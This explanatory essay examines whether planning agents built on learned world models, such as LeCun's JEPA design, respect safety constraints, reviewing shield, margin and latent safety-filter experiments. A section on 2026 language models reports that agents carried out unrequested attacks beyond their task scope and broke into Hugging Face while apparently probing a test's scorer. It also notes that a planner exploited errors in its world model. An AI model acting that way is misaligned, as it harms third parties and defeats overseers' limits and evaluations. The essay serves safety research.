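Critics doubt that a predictor can stay free of goals once people use it. Bengio and colleagues proposed such a predictor, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One reader commented on the paper that a program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player when someone plays its top-rated moves. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* raises the related worry that a predictor without goals, if asked how to achieve something, could describe steps that include building an agent.

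That essay also argues that a system cannot in general learn what causes what from observation alone, and has to act or rely on assumptions about causes. LeCun's program has this problem too, and FAIR's systems partly address it by training on recordings that include a robot's actions. Bengio's predictor would need to get similar data from people's experiments or from other agents.

### Guaranteed safe AI

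In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Bengio, proposed an approach they call guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts:

- a world model that describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world;
- a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier that produces a proof, which others can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model.

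LeCun's design has a world model, and its guardrails correspond to a safety specification, but it has no verifier. His planner samples candidate actions, scores them and picks the best. A verifier would have to show that no action the system could take violates the specification, or that the probability of a violation stays below a stated bound. The proof could cover a fast policy as well as a planner, because it doesn't depend on how the system chooses its actions. It would also rule out risking a child's safety to avoid a long detour.

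A proof is still only as reliable as the world model it uses. If the model leaves out the possibility that a child runs out, the verifier can validly prove that the playground is safe, and the robot will cross it. Guaranteed safe AI therefore requires a world model that experts can examine and that represents its own uncertainty. A JEPA's world model is a large network whose internal values have no labels, and methods for proving properties of neural networks cannot yet handle one close to the size of RoboJEPA, which has eight billion parameters.

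Writing the specification is also as hard as writing a guardrail. Engineers could define mathematically how close a moving knife may come to a person, and a small, hand-built model of the arm might be enough to prove that the robot obeys the rule. Empathy has no such definition, and a proof about Byrnes's frozen network would guarantee only that the agent keeps the network's score high.

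## Tests of whether planning agents respect constraints

As of December 2026, neither FAIR nor AMI Labs appears to have published a test of a guardrail objective in a JEPA agent, though LeCun was still presenting guardrails as part of the design that year. Other groups have run similar tests by adding safety terms or limits to planners built on learned world models, including LeWorldModel, and counting how often the robot broke the rule. These tests all concern physical rules, such as not hitting a parked car. No published test seems to cover submission to humans or empathy, the two guardrails LeCun considers essential.

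### A penalty and a shield in a parking lot

The closest test is in *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026). Its planner parks a simulated car, or a truck with a trailer, using a frozen LeWorldModel that receives overhead images of the lot. An episode counts as unsafe if the vehicle hits something, leaves the permitted area or jackknifes (folds up at the hitch).

One version of the planner closely follows LeCun's recipe. A small network estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle in each predicted state, and the objective adds a large penalty if the distance falls below zero. In another version, a shield rejects unsafe plans outright. The researchers also tested Nvidia's GR00T, a VLA they had fine-tuned on the parking tasks. Each cell gives the share of 96 episodes that ended with the vehicle correctly parked, then the share that were unsafe.

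| Method | Car | Truck and trailer | Car in a photorealistic lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA, no shield | 15.6% / 77.1% | 3.1% / 26.0% | – |
| Planner with a penalty | 29.2% / 36.5% | 35.4% / 41.7% | 57.3% / 12.5% |
| Planner with a shield | 84.4% / 0% | 82.3% / 0% | 99.0% / 0% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the penalty's failure to errors in the predicted states, errors in the network that estimates distance, and the fact that a finite penalty can't rule out violations. Their experiment does not show how much each contributed.

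The shield works in physical units, so its rules do not depend on what the learned numbers happen to mean:

1. One network translates the predicted representations into future positions and headings, and another marks the unsafe areas in the current image.
2. Before the test, the researchers compared such predictions with the real outcomes in 1,000 recordings. They drew a band around the predicted path wide enough to contain the whole real path about 95% of the time, a method called conformal prediction.
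3. The shield accepts a plan only up to the point where every position in the band is safe and the vehicle can still brake to a stop. After that point it substitutes braking.

Without a shield, the same planner was unsafe in 34.4% of the truck episodes. With a shield but no band to allow for error, unsafe episodes reappeared in the two simpler settings, so the band also helped prevent them.

The planner averages its best samples, so the shield checks the average as well as each sample. For example, passing a parked car on the left and passing it on the right may both be safe, but the average of the two paths goes through the car.

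Zero violations in 288 episodes is compatible with a true violation rate of about 1%. The mathematical guarantee assumes that obstacles stay still and that the network has found them all, so it does not cover a child who runs into the lot. It applies only to plans that resemble the recordings used to set the band, and those recordings came from an expert or an ordinary controller rather than from the planner's own search.

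### Limits that hold only in the model

A hard limit can fail as badly as a penalty if the planner applies it only to its predictions. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a modified LeWorldModel and gave the planner states to avoid. In one task, a simulated arm had to move a cube while keeping its gripper below 9 cm. The arm could reach the goal without lifting the cube above that height, but training had given the model a tendency to lift it. Without the height limit, the planner exceeded 9 cm every time. In another task, two arms had to move a rope around an obstacle.

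For each task, the table gives the share of about 35 runs that kept the rule, then the share that kept it and reached the goal.

| Planner | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0% / 0% | 54% / 54% |
| Rule applied to the predicted states | 25% / 22% | 78% / 69% |
| Rule with margins for prediction error | 94% / 94% | 100% / 89% |

Suppose the model predicts a height of 8.8 cm and can be wrong by 1 cm. The plan obeys the 9 cm limit in the model, but the real gripper may rise to 9.8 cm. A planner that allows for the error has to aim for 8 cm or less. These margins reduced success in the rope task, where 89% of runs reached the goal, compared with 100% without the rule.

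A planner can violate a constraint even when its world model correctly predicts the violation, if it has no better option. In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), the planner applied a safety limit in its model, but between a fifth and a quarter of episodes still ended in a violation. Most of these violations followed a plan that the model had already flagged as unsafe, and the system had no fallback. The tests covered two tasks, with 30 episodes per configuration.

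### Safety filters in latent space

A safety filter lets another controller choose actions and overrides it when danger is near. Engineers traditionally build one from equations of motion and an exact description of what to avoid, but nobody can write such a description for a hazard like spilled candy. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) instead computes the filter inside a learned world model.

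People first label the camera images in which a failure has happened. A classifier $\ell$ learns to give the representations of those images a negative number and all others a positive one. Reinforcement learning inside the world model then approximates a value for each state $z$:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{\ell(z),\; \max_a V(z')\right\}$$

Here $z'$ is the state the model predicts after action $a$. $V$ describes the worst moment ahead if the robot acts as well as it can from now on. Suppose the robot has just yanked an open bag of candy upward. Nothing has spilled, so $\ell$ is 0.5, but every available action leads to a spill with $\ell = -1$, so $V$ is already $-1$. The critic in LeCun's blueprint also predicts cost beyond the planner's horizon, but only at one later time, so it could miss a failure before or after it.

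Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter on a Franka arm that lifted an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that ended in a spill. A policy trained on deliberately bad demonstrations spilled candy in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled in 4, losing a single Skittle in 3 of those. The filter did not hinder a good policy, which spilled one Skittle in 15 runs with or without it.

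In a simulator, the robot had to pick up a block standing between two others. Training had penalized the policy for knocking the others over, but it still knocked them over in 36% of 50 runs. The filter reduced this to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%. A rival filter with a strict limit on predicted risk reduced it to 22% but left 70% of the runs unfinished.

The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colors, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags. Those bags are stiffer, and Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented them as similar to the Skittles bags while the world model had not learned how they move. They conclude that a filter protects only against outcomes the model can predict, so the training data has to include some failures. Developers can collect such data by spilling candy, but for injuries to people they would need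 simulators or dummies.

In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) trained a world model on recordings of a small simulated car, leaving out those in which it entered one of two forbidden zones. When the model simulated a drive into that zone, the predicted car jumped to a safe place, so the safety filter rated the drive as safe. To prevent this, they train several predictors and treat any action on which the predictors strongly disagree as a failure. This helps only if the predictors disagree when they are wrong. *When World Models Lie* (2026) addresses cases where the prediction is wrong but the uncertainty estimate stays low.

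The encoder can also omit information needed to detect danger. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that an encoder trained to predict its own next representation can minimize its loss while discarding every unstable part of a system's behavior. A system proven safe in the latent space may therefore still be unsafe in the real world.

Two other papers bear on LeCun's claim that designers can add a rule without retraining the world model. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that takes its rule at run time, as an image of the situation to avoid. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026), the rule is given in words. In some of the second filter's failures, the robot did no harm but jittered in front of an obstacle and never finished the task.

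### Why a wider search needs wider margins

Byrnes warned that a planner would exploit mistakes in its cost function. Ha and Schmidhuber had already reported in 2018 that a policy trained inside a world model, a learned simulation of a video game, exploited the model's mistakes. The policy found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, but those movements did not work in the real game.

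The more plans a planner compares, the more it tends to underestimate the cost of the one it picks. Suppose all the plans have the same true cost, and the predicted cost of each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The planner picks the plan with the lowest predicted cost, which is the one whose cost is most underestimated. On average, that underestimate is about 2.5 among 100 plans and 3.9 among 10,000. A safety margin of 3 would cover the average underestimate in the smaller search but not in the larger one.

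Plans differ in real quality, so a wider search also finds better ones. If true costs vary as much as the errors do, half of the chosen plan's predicted advantage is real. Searching 10,000 plans instead of 100 raises the real advantage from about 1.8 to 2.7, so the robot performs better, but the error in its predicted performance grows by the same amount.

The effect is weaker when the errors are correlated. If any two errors have a correlation of 0.9, the most favorable of 10,000 is only about 1.2 standard deviations above the error they share. But no margin based on the spread between plans can account for the shared error. For example, if the model fails to detect a child on every route, all the routes look equally safe.

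The narrow guarantee in the parking test matters because the truck's planner draws 3,840 samples each time it plans, and Kim and colleagues state that the 95% figure does not hold for all of them at once. The absence of violations suggests that the band was wide enough for these tasks, but nobody has shown that it would be wide enough for a much larger search.

### Language models in 2026

LeCun's safety claim is comparative, so it also depends on how well training and instructions keep language models within bounds. In September 2026, The Next Web reported on tests by the UK AI Security Institute of an early version of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model. The tests ran in simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack through a software supplier on targets outside the scope of its task. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%.

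A real case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test's scorer worked.

The incident supports LeCun's doubts about limits instilled only by training, since those limits did not stop the agents. It also raises a concern about his alternative, because the agents behaved like systems searching for a better score, which a planner that minimizes a written objective does by design. A guardrail would have helped only if the world model had predicted the break-in and some term in the objective had counted it as harmful.

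Developers can also give language-model agents a world model. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) reports that relying more on the world model's predictions did not steadily improve safety. Using the predictions to constrain the agent's actions gave useful protection in some cases, but the benefit varied between models and environments, and the constraints could reduce the number of tasks completed.

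### What a fair comparison would measure

The parking table compares a VLA without a shield to a planner with one, so it cannot show which design is safer. A fair test would run each with and without the same shield, and would include a planner with LeCun's guardrail terms.

Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, came closer to this in a simulator. A JEPA world model ranks candidate actions, and a separate shield with no learned parts can veto any of them. They write that the JEPA model provides no safety guarantee. Adding the ranking to the shield raised task success by 7 percentage points, with 600 episodes per version.

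Their other results show why collision rates alone are not enough to judge an agent. An agent that chose actions at random behind the shield collided in 7% of episodes, fewer than the 9% for JEPA ranking without a shield, but it completed only 31% of its tasks. One of their tables should be read with caution because it has the random detector missing 88% of collisions, although the researchers set each detector's threshold to catch 90%.

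A useful test would report at least the following:

- how often each system broke the rule, how badly, and how often it finished the task;
- how often it stopped or asked a person for help;
- how many dangers it missed when all systems had the same rate of false alarms;
- how violations changed as the planner compared 100, 1,000 or 10,000 plans;
- how it handled hazards missing from its training data, including moving people.

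The researchers would also have to define what it means to respect a rule. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) distinguishes limits on average cost, limits on the probability of a violation, and worst-case guarantees. A robot that hits someone once in 1,000 trips might satisfy a limit on average cost but would fail a worst-case guarantee. The researchers would also need enough trials to support their claim. Showing with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 0.1%, for example, takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

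Such a test is easiest to run in robotics, because VLAs and JEPA planners can already control the same robot arms. The results would not settle the comparison for agents that work on computers, where the Hugging Face incident happened. Comparing those agents would require a world model that predicts what commands do, as FAIR's Code World Model does for Python programs, and a guardrail that detects when a server belongs to someone else.
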